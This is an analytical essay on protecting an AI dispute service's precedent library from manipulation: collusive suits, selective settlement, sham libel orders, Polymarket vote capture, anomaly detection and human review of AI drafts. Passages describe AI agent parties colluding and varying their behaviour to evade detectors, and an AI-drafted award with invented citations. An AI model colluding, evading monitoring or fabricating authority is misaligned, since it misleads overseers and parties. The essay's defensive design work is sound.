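A decision can pass every accuracy test and still distort the library, because the AI decides only the disputes that reach it, using only the evidence that the parties submit. A company that expects hundreds of similar disputes has a reason to influence which ones the service decides first. If the company succeeds, the library may favour it overall, even if each stored decision is right on its own facts.

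### How parties can shape a library

The crudest method is to stage a collusive dispute, in which the two sides secretly want the same outcome and bring the case to obtain a useful decision. A seller could have a friend order an item, complain that it never arrived and then argue the claim badly.

US federal courts dismiss collusive suits. Varat, in *Collusive Suit*, lists three forms: the two sides manufacture a case to get a ruling, one side controls or pays for the other's case, or both want the same ruling. A suit is not collusive merely because one side doesn't fight it, since a defendant who never responds still has something to lose. Courts also accept test cases, which people bring to settle a legal question, if the parties are real opponents.

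A company can also use real opponents and choose the order in which the service hears them. Suppose a seller has 50 open complaints about parcels left in lobbies. It can refund the buyer who has a doorbell video and contest the claim of the buyer who wrote two sentences. The weak claim may deserve to lose, but that ruling will guide decisions on strong claims that come later.

If the company always does this, it settles every case it might lose and only its wins enter the library. The law professor Marc Galanter described this strategy in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and prosecutors, from "one-shotters", such as an accident victim or a spouse in a divorce. A repeat player has many similar cases and little at stake in any one of them, so it can "play for rules", giving up money in one case to get a better rule for later ones.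 A one-shotter will never need the rule and sensibly takes the money. Galanter therefore expected the cases that become precedents to favour repeat players.

Suppose a seller faces 100 disputes on a question that no precedent answers. The facts vary, and the seller would win 40 of the disputes if all were decided. It predicts the result correctly 80% of the time and settles whenever it expects to lose.

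| | Seller would win | Seller would lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller settles | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Service decides | 32 | 12 | 44 |

The seller wins 32 of the 44 decided cases, or 73%. The chance that the first decision on the question favours the seller has risen from 40% to 73%, and the chance that the first three all do has risen from 6% to 38%. Waiting for two confirming decisions is therefore a much weaker safeguard if all three involve the same seller. An accuracy audit would not detect this skew, because all 44 decisions could be correct.

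The strategy is also cheap. The seller would have lost 48 of the settled cases anyway, so settling costs it only the 8 it would have won, or $400 at $50 a dispute. A typical precedent in the invented service guides about 100 later cases a year. If the seller is a party to half of them, a favourable precedent raises its wins in those 50 cases from 20 to 44, which is worth $1,200 a year.

Galanter called the essay speculative and listed several reasons why the effect might be smaller. Few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rules are. Companies also act through employees, who may worry that a large payout would look bad for them and so fight a case that the company ought to settle. The essay's figures on the US government are mixed. Its lawyers appealed to the Supreme Court in only about a tenth of the cases where they could have, while their opponents did so in nearly half. The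 government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two thirds, so its selectivity seems to have gained it little there.

*The two motifs of why the haves come out ahead* reports that later research supports the broader claim that repeat players win more often. Better lawyers or stronger cases could explain this, as could playing for rules. A study of a British ombudsman scheme, *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, tentatively suggests that informal services are harder to influence in this last way because their decisions follow no fixed rules. A service that adds a precedent library would lose some of that protection.

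### Why cheap decisions make this easier

Going to court is slow and expensive, which limits how often anyone can try to manufacture a precedent. An automated service removes much of that limit. Suppose a party wants a ruling that the AI reaches only by mistake, in 15% of novel cases. If the party stages 20 disputes with slightly different facts and the mistakes are independent, it has a 96% chance of getting the ruling at least once (1 − 0.85²⁰). At $10 per filing, all 20 disputes would cost $200 in fees.

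Because decisions are cheap, the curator can also have the winning dispute decided another 20 times, which would show that the AI usually reaches the opposite result. The archive would also contain the 17 or so failed attempts. The trick works best on a service that admits a decision because it is the first of its kind and never checks the rest.

AI also makes it easier to choose which cases to settle, because it can help predict how they will be decided. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five AI models on 259 disputed bets from Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events. Using only information from before the official vote, the best model matched the official result in 89.6% of cases and the worst in 71.4%. A party that could run the same model as the dispute service might do better, because it would be predicting the model's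 own answer instead of a vote by people.

Models were much worse at predicting which bets would lead to a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company may therefore find it hard to plan years ahead, but it can instead wait for complaints to arrive and then choose among them.

Fast decisions add to the problem. A legal question can take years to reach an appeals court, which gives other interested people time to hear about it. A service that decides within days could store a precedent before anyone else knows the question exists.

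The unsigned sketch *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* proposes filing fees, a cap on the number of disputes each party can bring, and a random choice of AI model for each case. Choosing the model at random makes the result harder to predict. A $10 filing fee means little to a large seller but may stop a buyer from claiming for a $15 lamp. A cap works only if the service can detect when several accounts belong to one person.

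### Staged disputes in court

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1943) shows that a staged lawsuit can look ordinary on paper. During the Second World War, a tenant sued a landlord for charging more than federal rent controls allowed. The landlord replied that the law behind the controls was unconstitutional, and the trial court agreed.

The tenant had sued at the landlord's request, under a false name. The tenant never hired, paid or met the lawyer who appeared for the tenant, did not know who had paid the $15 filing fee, and had not read the complaint. The tenant learned from a local newspaper how much money the suit demanded. The trial judge's opinion suggests that nobody filed a brief for the tenant.

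The US government, which had joined the case to defend the law, exposed the arrangement. It obtained a sworn statement from the tenant, which the landlord did not deny. The trial court refused to reopen the case, but the Supreme Court cancelled the judgment and ordered the suit dismissed.

The case concerns precedent because the landlord wanted a ruling on a law that affected many others. The government did not claim that either side had given the court false facts, so a dispute service that only checked whether the evidence was genuine would have missed the collusion. The signs of it were who paid, who chose the lawyers and how little the losing side did.

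#### Sham libel suits

People can also use fake lawsuits to get a single court order. Google often removes a web page from its search results if someone sends it a court order that calls the page defamatory. This gave some people a reason to obtain orders without facing the page's author in court.

Levy and Volokh's *Dozens of suspicious court cases, with missing defendants* describes about 25 such lawsuits across the United States. The plaintiffs supposedly represented themselves, yet their papers shared passages of legal wording. Every defendant supposedly agreed to the order, and some courts issued it in less than a week. Fifteen of the cases gave an address for the defendant, but a private investigator who checked those addresses found none of the defendants.

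Eugene Volokh, a law professor, then searched more widely for *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021). The article's introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, counts about 700 apparently legitimate libel orders that people had sent to Google between 2012 and October 2016. It also counts more than 200 that were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious:

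| Type of suspicious order | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Forged court order | Over 90 |
| Real lawsuit with no real attempt to find the defendant | 60 |
| Real lawsuit against a defendant who may not exist | Over 30 |
| Real defendant who falsely claims to have written the page | Over 30 |
| Attempt to remove government documents or newspaper articles | 10 |

More than one in five of these orders was therefore suspect. That rate applies only to orders that people sent to Google, and the rate for lawsuits in general is probably much lower. The true rate among the orders sent to Google could be higher, because Volokh could not tell how many of the 700 involved frauds too subtle to notice.

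None of these suits set a precedent. Each produced one order about particular web pages. They still closely parallel a precedent library in one respect, because Google relied on the result of a dispute it had not seen, as an AI does when it retrieves a stored decision. The judges had little reason for suspicion, since both sides appeared to agree.

It was mostly people outside the lawsuits who exposed them. Yelp, the review website, warned a man in Georgia that it was about to remove his review of a dentist because of a court order against him. He had never been sued. The order named a man in Baltimore with almost the same name, who apparently did not exist.

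In Rhode Island, the organisation behind a debt-relief website joined a suit that targeted its pages. Public Citizen, whose lawyer represented the organisation, says its client wanted the case dismissed and hoped to learn who had filed it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island's *Smith v. Garcia* records that the organisation identified Richart Ruddie as the person who had caused the lawsuit and the fraudulent consent order to be filed. Ruddie ran companies that charged at least $6,000 to remove unwanted search results. According to Public Citizen, he agreed to ask courts in three other cases to cancel their orders. A settlement also required him and his company to pay $71,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparently-fake-defendant libel lawsuit watch*.

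One judge in California became suspicious and told both parties to come to a hearing. The court's records show no hearing. Instead, someone filed a similar case between the same plaintiff and defendant in another county and obtained the order there. A dispute service should therefore record withdrawn disputes and check whether the same claim returns under a new case number.

### Settling a case to erase a ruling

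A party that has lost can try to have the decision removed. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), the owner of an Idaho shopping mall had gone bankrupt, and its lender lost an argument in an appeals court about what the owners of a bankrupt business may keep. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the two sides settled before it did. The lender then asked the Court to cancel the appeals court's ruling.

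All the justices refused, reasoning that the lender had given up its chance to overturn the ruling when it chose to settle. They also quoted an earlier opinion that precedents "are not merely the property of private litigants". Courts may still cancel a ruling after a settlement in exceptional circumstances, but the parties' agreement to ask for it is not enough.

The lender had argued that more people would settle if they could erase rulings this way. The court replied that the option might also discourage early settlements, because a company could go to trial knowing that it could later pay to settle and have a bad ruling erased. The justices admitted that they could not tell which effect was larger.

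Public Justice's *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership* says that erasing rulings had let wealthy repeat litigants buy and destroy them. Public Justice is an advocacy group that had argued for this result, so its account is partisan, but it describes the same incentive Galanter identified. Another appeals court refused to cancel a ruling even though the settlement depended on cancelling it, as Judge Sack explained in *ATSI Communications, Inc. v. Shaar Fund, Ltd* (2008).

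These cases directly concern precedent, and a dispute service can easily copy their rule. If the parties settle after the AI has issued a decision, the settlement should end their dispute, but the decision should stay in the archive and still be considered for the library.

The rule doesn't help with cases that settle before a decision, such as the 56 settled disputes in the earlier example, because they would leave no ruling to protect. This is the larger gap, and courts have no good way to close it because they can't force people to continue a dispute.

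### When a few people control the votes

Polymarket bets show a different weakness, because the people who decide disputes may have an interest in the result. Someone proposes the outcome of a bet and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the proposal becomes final. About 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Holders of a digital token called UMA then vote, with one vote per token, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. The system is supposed to be safe because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it.

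That assumption is weaker if a few holders already own most of the tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a vote. It also notes that successful attacks could lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million wagered. The bet paid out as "yes" after a large UMA holder voted that way, even though no agreement had been reached, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused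 refunds.

Other disputes are harder to classify, because an honest voter and a self-interested one can reach the same answer to a vague question, and the vote alone is not enough to tell them apart. In 2025, people bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters decided that this did not count. Wen and colleagues report that traders complained of centralised control, while UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit the following month alleged that the process is open to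 manipulation.

Each UMA vote settles a single bet, so these cases concern outcomes, not precedent. They are relevant to a precedent library because someone must also vote on or approve what goes into it. The *SoK* survey recommends secret ballots, random selection of voters and larger panels on appeal. A service could use all three for decisions about its library and exclude anyone with a pending dispute on the same question.

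### What anomaly detection measures

Anomaly detection is a statistical search for cases, parties or outcomes that depart from the expected pattern. The design sketch would monitor how often parties file, when they file, whom they oppose and how often they win. The sham libel suits suggest adding shared wording and addresses. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | What the curator counts | Innocent explanation |
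|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | Disputes between the same two parties | A customer orders from the same shop every week |
| Shared links | Opponents with the same representative, payment account, address or device | Two members of a household trade with each other |
| Undefended claims | Cases in which one side concedes or sends no evidence | The claim is too small to be worth the effort |
| Unusual win rate | A party's wins compared with those of similar parties | The party keeps better records |
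| Timing | Answers within minutes, or a burst of claims on a new question | A seller uses automatic replies, or shipped a faulty batch |

The curator has to compare each count with what would happen by chance across the whole service. Suppose that sellers win 70% of their disputes, and one seller has won 20 out of 20. The chance of this is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, for any one seller. But if the 50,000 disputes involve 2,500 sellers with 20 disputes each, about two honest sellers will have a perfect record every year by luck.

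Accounts also don't reliably identify the people behind them. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) examined who proposes the outcomes of Polymarket bets. In September 2025, one account made 66% of the 13,707 proposals studied. The data do not reveal who owns an account or whether two accounts belong to the same person, so the true concentration could be higher. A dispute service has better data on this if it verifies identities and holds payment details. That month, 99.8% of first proposals matched the final result, but this is only partly reassuring because a proposal becomes final when nobody challenges it.

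#### Warnings that nobody acted on

A statistical warning is useless if nobody follows it up. In 2010, David Daugherty, a judge who decided disability claims for the US Social Security Administration in West Virginia, approved more than 99% of the claims he decided, while judges nationally approved about 60%. Eric Conn, a lawyer in Kentucky, was secretly paying him, and Daugherty assigned Conn's cases to himself.

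Two employees in Daugherty's office had been warning managers since at least 2007, but he stayed in the job until 2011, when The Wall Street Journal published his approval rate. He and the lawyer both pleaded guilty in 2017. The stronger evidence was his high approval rate combined with the way the lawyer's cases kept reaching him. The rate alone proves little, since a lenient judge would also have a high one.

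The fraud affected individual awards and set no precedents, but it shows why the service's own staff should be monitored as well as the parties. AI models can't take bribes, but someone could still bribe the employee who chooses which model or reviewer receives a case. Someone outside the team that runs the service should also receive the warnings, because managers who like fast, uncontested decisions have a reason to ignore them.

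Prosecutors in the Chinese city of Shaoxing have used software to search civil judgments for signs of sham lawsuits. The software compares many judgments to find patterns that no judge would notice in a single case. Prosecutors still have to investigate the leads it produces.

#### Measuring selective settlement

In selective settlement, each dispute looks normal on its own, and the pattern appears only in which disputes settle before a decision. A curator can look for this by comparing how often a party settles disputes on open questions with how often it settles disputes on questions that a precedent already answers. A seller that normally settles 10% of its disputes but settles 56% of those on one open question may be settling the cases it expects to lose so that a case it expects to win sets the precedent.

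The service could also have the AI privately decide a sample of the settled disputes, without affecting the parties. In the earlier example, the seller would win only 8 of the 56 settled cases, or 14%, compared with 73% of the cases it let the service decide. A gap this large would show that the stored decisions are not typical. The method works only if the parties submitted their evidence before settling. The service should tell users that it may run this check on settled disputes.

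A large gap is a reason to write the holding narrowly, or to wait for a case in which the other side has strong evidence. It isn't evidence of misconduct, because settling weak cases is legal and usually sensible.

### How many flags are right?

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if collusion is rare. Let *p* be the share of cases that are collusive, *s* the share of collusive cases that the detector catches, and *h* the share of honest cases that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

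s × p / (s × p + h × (1 − p))

Suppose the invented service has a detector that catches 80% of collusive cases and flags 5% of honest ones. It could run the detector on all its disputes or only on the candidate precedents:

| | All disputes | Candidate precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 50,000 | 500 |
| Collusive cases (assumed) | 50 | 5 |
| Collusive cases flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Honest cases flagged | About 2,498 | About 25 |
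| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but its flags are more reliable for candidate precedents because collusion is assumed to be ten times as common among them. That assumption is plausible if colluders are trying to create precedents. The workload also falls from about 2,540 investigations a year to 29.

The rate of collusion is a guess, and it matters more than anything else in the table. If 20% of candidates were collusive, which is close to the rate of suspect orders Volokh found, 80% of the flags would be right. The curator can estimate the real rate by investigating a random sample of candidates, including ones the detector did not flag.

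Requiring two signs instead of one also helps. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 72% of the candidates that fail both will be collusive, but requiring both will catch only 64% of the collusive cases. Real signs often overlap, so the gain will usually be smaller. For example, two members of a household may share both an address and a payment account, and that should count as one sign.

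#### What a flag can justify

About six in seven flagged candidates would be honest, so a flag alone can justify further questions but not a penalty such as refusing a refund, fining a party or closing an account. The service can keep a flagged decision out of the library until a person has looked at it, and can ask each side who paid its fees, who wrote its submissions and whether it knows the other side.

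Delay is acceptable because it affects only the precedent, and the honest parties still receive their decision and their money on time. By the earlier estimates, a good precedent prevents about 3 errors a year, so holding back 25 honest candidates for a month would cause about 6 extra errors. If the 4 collusive candidates were all wrong, admitting them would add about 300 errors a year.

A candidate without a flag may still be collusive. The detector would miss one of the five collusive candidates each year, and that one could determine the result in about 80 later cases. A decision that would be worth a lot of money to one company deserves a closer look, whether or not the detector flagged it.

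### When the parties are AI agents

Some users will let AI agents file and answer disputes for them, and those agents could collude without any person having planned it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort the tools that people use against collusion into five groups and suggest an equivalent of each for AI agents. The paper is conceptual, and its authors did not test the full set of tools. Applied to a dispute service, the five might look like this:

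| Human tool | Equivalent for AI agents | Possible use in a dispute service |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Restrict what an agent can do, or exclude it | Suspend an agent that staged a dispute |
| Leniency and rewards for informants | Spare the first agent that reports the scheme | Waive penalties for the first party to confess |
| Monitoring and audits | Record agents' messages and actions, and audit some at random | Investigate a random share of candidate precedents |
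| Market design | Limit communication and mix the participants | Choose the AI model at random |
| Governance | Separate the overseers from the operators | Keep the detector away from staff who are paid by case volume |

Leniency is attractive because statistics rarely prove collusion, but a participant's testimony can, as the tenant's sworn statement did in the *Johnson* case. In a European cartel of truck makers, the first company to confess avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. A service could reduce this risk by waiving penalties without paying rewards.

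Penalties are harder to apply to software than to people. A developer can easily copy an agent, change it slightly and re-enter it under a new name. It makes more sense to hold the agent's owner responsible, through a verified identity or a deposit that the owner forfeits.

AI agents also make some warning signs less useful. Shared legal wording helped Levy and Volokh connect the sham lawsuits, because people who represent themselves seldom write the same phrases independently. If thousands of honest users ask the same AI model to write their claims, shared wording will be normal. Idowu and colleagues describe the general difficulty as telling coordination from correlation, since agents with similar training may behave alike without agreeing to. The curator can measure how similar the claims of unrelated users normally are.

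### Careful colluders look ordinary

A party that knows what the detector measures can avoid detection. It can use two people with no visible connection, give each a separate account, wait a few days before answering and have the losing side put up a reasonable defence. Idowu and colleagues expect AI agents to learn similar tricks, such as randomly varying their behaviour or changing its pattern over time. The design sketch also states that sophisticated collusion is difficult to detect. A service can keep its thresholds secret, but a determined party can learn something about them by filing disputes and seeing which ones the service delays.

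Random audits are harder to evade because they do not depend on a pattern. If the curator investigates 10% of candidates at random, a party that stages five disputes has a 41% chance of facing at least one investigation (1 − 0.9⁵). An investigation may find nothing, so the chance of discovery is lower. Requiring confirmation from unrelated parties also makes collusion harder, since the colluders must stage several convincing disputes or wait for real ones, whose results they do not control.

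Letting outsiders object was the most successful defence in the court cases. The US government exposed the *Johnson* suit, and the owner of the targeted website exposed the one in Rhode Island. Both stood to lose from the result and had the right to join the case. Buyers in an automated service would not normally hear about a dispute between two strangers. Before admitting a candidate precedent, the service could publish an anonymised summary of the question and invite comments from anyone the answer would affect. Many one-time buyers would never read the summary, so the service should also send it to consumer groups and small sellers' associations.

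## Human review of precedent-setting decisions

Tests and objections can raise doubts about a candidate precedent, but a person usually has to decide whether it is wrong. The invented service has only 500 candidates a year, so someone can read them all. This helps only if the reader notices enough of the mistakes. In the largest experiment on this kind of review, expert reviewers had no measurable effect.

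### When a person should look

A service should send a dispute to a person when retrieval finds no close precedent, because the decision may guide every later case on the question. But retrieval compares wording, so it can miss a new question described in familiar language. A complaint about a parcel that vanished from a shared locker reads much like any other missing-parcel complaint, even if no precedent covers lockers. The AI should therefore also check whether the retrieved precedent's holding covers the point in dispute, and refer the case to a person if it does not.

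Disagreement between repeated runs is another good reason to involve a person, though agreement should not excuse a novel case from review.

Reviewing a precedent prevents more errors when the precedent will guide more cases. Suppose a candidate precedent has a 15% chance of being wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of wrong candidates, and a wrong precedent leads to an error in every case it guides. If the precedent would guide 10 cases a year, review prevents an average of about one error a year. If it would guide 1,000, review prevents about 105.

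An anomaly flag also justifies a review. The reviewer should assess the merits before learning about the flag, because suspecting collusion could bias their judgment of an honest case.

Finally, either party should be able to ask for a review. The loser often knows what the decision got wrong, though a one-time user may not realise that the decision could become a precedent unless the service explains this. Requests can also skew the library. If a large seller asks for a review of every loss and reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of correct decisions, the library will lose some correct wins for buyers but keep the seller's wins. The curator can offset this by reviewing a similar win for the seller for each such request.

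Extra triggers quickly add to reviewers' workload. If 3% of ordinary disputes triggered a three-hour review, the service would need about 4,500 more hours a year. It can instead use the triggers to decide how long each review should take. Spending nine hours on each of the 100 most important candidates and an hour and a half on each of the other 400 takes 1,500 hours, the same as spending three hours on all 500. The service should also review a few random cases that set off none of the triggers, because otherwise nobody would learn what the triggers miss.

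### What review costs and what it saves

Of the 500 candidates, 75 are wrong and 425 are right. Suppose a reviewer spends three hours on each, catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. On average, 22.5 wrong candidates and 403.75 right ones enter the library:

library error rate = 22.5 / (22.5 + 403.75) ≈ 5.3%

If the AI decides without a precedent wherever the reviewer rejected one, wrong decisions fall from 6,500 to about 2,600 a year. The reviews take 1,500 hours, roughly one full-time job, or less than two minutes for each of the 50,000 disputes the candidates could affect.

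Reviewing every decision would take 150,000 hours, or about 100 full-time jobs, and could add more errors than it removes. Without a library, the AI gets 2,550 decisions wrong and 47,450 right. The same reviewer would correct 1,785 of the mistakes but wrongly reverse about 2,370 correct decisions, raising the total number of wrong decisions to about 3,100.

Mistaken rejections do much less damage when the reviewer is only choosing precedents. Rejecting a typical correct precedent allows about 4 errors a year that it would have prevented. Admitting a wrong one adds about 76 errors, because the AI makes about 81 with it and would make 5 without it. A reviewer who has serious doubts about a precedent should therefore reject it.

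The benefit depends heavily on the share of wrong candidates that the reviewer catches:

| Wrong candidates caught | Library error rate | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 15% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 5,400 |
| 50% | 8.5% | 3,700 |
| 70% | 5.3% | 2,600 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 1,500 |

A reviewer who catches only 20% takes the same 1,500 hours and leaves the service with more than twice the 2,500 errors it would make without a library. A reviewer would need to catch about 72% to bring errors down to 2,500, so even one who catches 70% leaves slightly more.

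The library compares better if the AI would otherwise keep often getting these questions wrong. If it had a 15% chance of error each time they came up, it would make 7,500 errors without a library and about 4,200 with one that this reviewer had checked. Reviewers can also correct the wrong decisions they catch instead of rejecting them. In the original example, that would cut the errors from about 2,600 to about 2,400.

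### An experiment on nearly 600,000 cases

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from US veterans after the government refuses their claims for disability payments or other benefits. Its roughly 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, the same caseload as the invented service. For more than a decade, the board chose 5–10% of its draft decisions at random and had full-time staff attorneys check them. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

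Because decisions were chosen for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed ones should have been alike in every other respect. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court above the board sent decisions back. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result.

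The reviewers seem to have missed most of what the court later objected to. They flagged defective reasoning at one sixth of the court's rate for the same decisions, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers. If a reviewer of precedents caught one wrong candidate in six, the invented service would do slightly worse than in the 20% row of the table.

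The article also reports that when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court reversed or returned three quarters of them. This figure may overstate the share of all approved decisions that were wrong, because veterans presumably appeal the weaker decisions more often, and the court often returns a case for an inadequate explanation without ruling that the result was wrong.

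#### Why expert review failed

The board used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported to Congress and the public as 91–95%. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered that rate. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Ho's colleague David Ames, who used to run the review office, told Stanford News (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019) that some of the board's most talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

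Time pressure may have added to the errors. Each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, or about one every hour and a half, and a case typically involved thousands of pages. One judge told the researchers that the pace had forced him to sign decisions he would once have refused to sign.

Several weaknesses remained years later, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency. Reviewers looked only for errors that the board called "undebatable". The judge received a memo only if a majority of the review team and its chief agreed, and could then ignore it. The board did not check whether judges corrected the errors.

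That standard would be far too lenient for a precedent library. Admitting a wrong precedent costs the invented service about 19 times as much as rejecting a right one, so reviewers should act on reasonable doubts as well as obvious mistakes.

The experiment tested one programme, in which human judges wrote the drafts, so it does not show that all review fails. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, proposes reforms based on a pilot that Ames designed, and argues that internal review needs outside pressure to work. A dispute service could sensibly start by having one team correct candidate precedents and another measure accuracy, so that nobody looks worse for finding mistakes.

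A service could also run the same experiment on its own candidates. It would review a random half and keep both halves out of the library while an outside panel decides a sample from each. If review cuts the share of wrong candidates from 15% to about 5%, sampling 150 from each half would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Reviewing a draft written by AI

A reviewer who receives a complete, well-written AI draft may adopt its answer without really deciding the case. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that it could gradually turn arbitrators from independent decision-makers into people who validate an algorithm's conclusions. Martin, in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that any first draft influences later decisions, and that an AI draft is especially persuasive because it looks like a lawyer's work. Both arguments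 are plausible, but neither measures how often reviewers accept wrong drafts.

A simple model shows how much deference could matter. Suppose a reviewer thinks carefully about some drafts and accepts the rest, and catches 90% of the mistakes in the drafts that receive careful thought:

share of mistakes caught = 0.9 × share of drafts considered carefully

A reviewer must consider 78% of the drafts carefully to catch 70% of the mistakes, and one who considers only 22% carefully catches 20%. Both would sign the same number of forms and could point to sensible reasons in every draft they approved. The legal expert in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment found no unsound analysis even in pairs of AI answers that reached opposite results, so a tired reviewer would find little in a draft's reasoning to warn them that its result is wrong.

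*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested AI assistance with 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts. One group received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training about technology and law, and a third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. This is good evidence that training affects how judges use AI, but judges who use an assistant more often may check its work either more or less carefully.

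*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which involved judges and staff of the Los Angeles County court, examines a task closer to a curator's. In a default case the defendant has not responded, so the reviewer may be the only person looking for faults in the claim. The study draws on earlier research suggesting that an AI's explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. A service should therefore not assume that longer reasons will make reviewers more accurate. A link to the evidence that decided the case may be more useful, because the reviewer can check it.

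### The arbitrator who cited invented cases

The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) seems to have involved an extreme case of deference. A care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement came nearly three years after the body refused to pay, and the parties' agreement allowed 90 days.

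The arbitrator's own legal reasoning relied on a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the decisions and the award did not exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. A real decision with a number similar to the award's involved a 30-day deadline set by statute, but the arbitrator had cited the award to support deadlines set by contract.

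The judge found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI and failed to check the output. In April 2026 he set the award aside and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

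The court could not reconsider the merits and did not find that the result was wrong. It also rejected a separate argument that the 90-day deadline made the award contrary to public policy. But even a correct award would set a bad precedent if its citations were invented, because later decisions could repeat them. That was a realistic danger here, because the agreement required the parties' awards to go into a registry.

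The losing side exposed the problem. The health body, which had won, defended the award and argued that the court should not infer the use of AI without expert evidence. If nobody had wanted to challenge the result, the citations might have gone unnoticed.

The ruling does not forbid arbitrators from using AI, and the judge suggested that an award might survive if the AI's role was small or the error less important. Deference to the AI will be harder to prove if it invents nothing. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could recognise overreliance without such glaring mistakes. In a dispute service, software can easily confirm that every precedent cited in a draft exists. The reviewer is then free to check whether each one supports the point it is cited for, which the decision on the statutory deadline did not.

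### How the AI Arbitrator's drafts are checked

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator also produces draft awards, but its users agree to this in advance. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* treats that consent as an important difference from the Canadian case, and suggests that parties who have agreed to let AI decide will have little basis for challenging an award because AI decided it. If so, the arbitrator's review of the draft is an even more important safeguard.

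Arbitrators in these cases receive special training in reviewing AI analysis and are responsible for correcting any mistakes before they issue the award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. A committee oversees the model's output. *A Human in the Loop* (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the arbitrator has access to the full case record. A reviewer who saw only the AI's summary could not notice evidence that the AI had left out.

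The parties never see the draft award, so they cannot point out a misapplied rule, an irrelevant precedent or an invented citation before the arbitrator signs.

The American Arbitration Association does not say in that document how often arbitrators change the drafts. In a February 2026 article, it describes evaluating the system for reliability and bias but gives neither results nor a rate of changes. There may have been little to report, as the system had not issued an award by March.

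Even a published rate of changes would be hard to interpret. In the invented service, the reviewer who catches 70% of wrong candidates rejects about 74 of the 500, or 15%. Someone who rejected 15% of candidates at random would have the same rate of changes but catch only 15% of the wrong ones. A more useful report would include how often reviewers change the result, not just the wording, and how they score on drafts that contain known errors.

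### How to design the review

The evidence for particular safeguards is mostly indirect, so a service should test each one on its own reviewers.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer cannot defer to it. Suppose this reviewer works from the original evidence, is right in 90% of novel cases, and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The two will agree on 390 of the 500 candidates, and 7 or 8 of those will be wrong (1.9%). The other 110 can go to a second reviewer.

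The advantage shrinks if the AI and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, about 4.4% of the decisions they agree on will be wrong. Giving the reviewer the AI's summary instead of the evidence would probably raise the correlation, so hiding only the AI's verdict is not enough.

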